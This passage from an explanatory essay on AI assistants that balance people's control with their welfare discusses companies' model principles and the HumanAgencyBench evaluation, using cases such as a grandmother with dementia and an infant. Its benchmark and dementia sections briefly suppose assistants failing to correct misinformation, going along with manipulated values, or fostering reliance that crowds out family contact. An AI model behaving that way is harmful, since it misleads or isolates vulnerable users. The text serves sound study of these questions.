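where q(g) is the probability that she has goal g. Equal weights give the same answer as before about the dying grandmother, that the drug costs her 1 bit. If the assistant instead believes there is an 80% chance that she wants freedom from pain, and a 10% chance each for the radio and the lamp, the drug takes her from log₂ 0.2 to log₂ 0.8, a gain of 2 bits.

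Designers could change how fast the assistant learns and forgets goals to move it anywhere between a purely empowering agent and one that helps people with what they seem to want. The mixture helps the infant less. If he cries the same way for food, company and pain relief, the assistant learns little from his crying and has to rely on its starting beliefs about what infants want.

### Written principles for assistants now in use

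Companies that sell general-purpose assistants have not made control the only aim. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and to minimise harm (OpenAI, 2025). Its top-level rules are mostly prohibitions, including rules against causing direct physical harm to people, and no user or developer can override them. Below that level, instructions from OpenAI outrank those from developers, which outrank those from users. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI puts as many of its own rules as possible at the lowest level, where context alone can override them.

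This reverses the floor design by making protection from harm the floor and having the assistant serve its users' choices above it. That suits the lodger, who can tell the assistant to leave him alone, better than the infant, who is not a user and gives no instructions. An assistant that ignored the infant's earache would not have caused it, so a rule against causing harm might not apply unless his mother had asked the assistant to listen for him. The dog is in a similar position, although laws against cruelty would give it some protection because the top-level rules also forbid breaking the law.

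The document leaves much of the garden door case to judgment. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally overrides the earlier one. If the grandmother and her daughter both count as users in the same conversation, whether the door opens would depend on who spoke last. OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy, but someone still has to decide whether locking in a confused woman undermines her autonomy or protects her. If two top-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible when the request is to write something dangerous, but in a house it would leave the door as it was and do nothing about the infant's pain.

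Later updates give more weight to wellbeing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a top-level section meant to support people's ties to the wider world and discourage emotional reliance on the assistant. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified what kinds of relationship an assistant should have with them. OpenAI's summary of the December principles starts with a commitment to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. It also includes a commitment to treat teenagers without condescension, but not as adults.

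Setting different rules by age is convenient because users can state their age when they sign up. Dementia is much harder to handle this way because the grandmother may not know or accept that she has it, and rules strict enough for her worst days would restrict her on her best ones.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's Claude models. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing" among the constitution's core values. Such a list resembles the weighted design without a number for λ. The essay argues that these values make the autonomous, rational individual the basic unit of moral concern. That worry is fair for self-determination, which means little for an infant, but an infant has wellbeing whether or not he can reason.

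The essay also reports that the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so that Claude presents balanced views instead of taking a side. An assistant that only talks can do this when someone asks how much a hen matters, but one that controls the henhouse door has to act on some answer. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a model built into care equipment might need its own principles.

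### What HumanAgencyBench rewards

Written principles describe how companies intend their models to behave, and OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully follow the company's own. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models behaved. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. This requires more than control measured in bits, since an infant's kicks may move a mobile without the infant intending it. The definition also covers only human beings.

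The researchers chose six behaviours that they think support agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500 varied, good-quality ones.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Requests help but leaves out something crucial | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42% |
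| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false statement | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33% |

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault, to a minimum of zero. In one test, a student wanted help understanding a statistical result without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and kept all ten points, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the result outright and got zero.

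Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25% against 56% for Meta's. Newer models were not consistently better. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how unevenly agency support develops than of how any current assistant behaves.

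To check o3's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between individual people and the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking is therefore fairly consistent, but people differ a lot over what supports agency.

### Users who are confused or very young

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the benchmark's scores as targets, and the grandmother's case shows why. If she said that her husband, who died years ago, would be home for dinner, a high-scoring assistant would correct her. She might then grieve as if she had just heard the news, forget it by morning, and grieve again the next evening. If she decided to sell her jewellery to whichever buyer had a palindrome for a surname, an assistant would score well for helping her. A carer would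 first want to know whether she had always loved palindromes or was confused about what she was selling.

Deferring decisions can fail a child in the same way. If a seven-year-old asks whether to run away from home and promises to do what the assistant tells him, he needs a clear no and an adult's help, not a balanced list of considerations that leaves the decision to him. But a high score on maintaining social boundaries matters more for a young child than for an adult, because the child may find it harder to understand that an assistant cannot be a friend in the ordinary sense.

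The benchmark also gives each model one message and marks one reply, but many harms to dependent users would build up over months, as when an assistant answers so many of the grandmother's questions that her daughter stops talking to her. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of existing AI agent, including agents for health, learning and elderly care, and concluded that evaluations rarely measure lost agency, effects on relationships or long-term wellbeing. It proposes judging an assistant by what a person can understand, decide, do and sustain over time, with the preservation of agency as one measure alongside wellbeing.

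A useful test would send the same request from users with different abilities and check whether the assistant adjusted its help correctly. The test would have to penalise mistakes in both directions, since an assistant could otherwise score well by treating every old person as confused. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest asking teachers to judge how well models encourage learning. Dementia nurses and people with early dementia could similarly judge the grandmother's conversations.

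### Does adding welfare bring back the guessing?

Defenders of a pure agency objective can reply that adding any other aim brings back two problems they were trying to avoid. Someone has to decide what is good for the grandmother, and the assistant has to guess how she is doing by that standard. Heitzig and Potham make a version of this point about rival proposals. They think an approach based on people's values needs even stronger assumptions about how well an AI understands the world than one based on people's goals. They also note that London and Heidari's model requires a deep grasp of meaning and a list of basic capabilities that is hard to compile.

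Some researchers who want AI to promote welfare share the concern. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life could push everyone towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They propose letting users and communities choose what the system pursues. The lodger could then ask for help with his meditation, and the adult could ask for an assistant that just follows instructions. The grandmother might have chosen while she was well. The infant cannot choose, so other people would have to decide for him.

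The reply is strongest for goods that vary from person to person. An assistant would need to know the lodger very well to conclude that more friends would make him happier, so it is better off leaving that judgment to him. But it can tell that the infant's earache is bad for him while knowing almost nothing else about him. Designers can therefore include pain, hunger, cold and fear in the objective without making the assistant guess what anyone considers a good life.

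Ding and colleagues begin with a case between these two, in which an older person misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it, been confused, had side effects, or decided to refuse it. An assistant whose only objective was her control could put the tablets within reach and leave the choice to her, without guessing which explanation was true. That would work well if she had forgotten, and it would respect her decision if she had refused. But if she was confused, she might take the dose twice, and if the tablets were making her ill, she would need somebody to notice and call the doctor.
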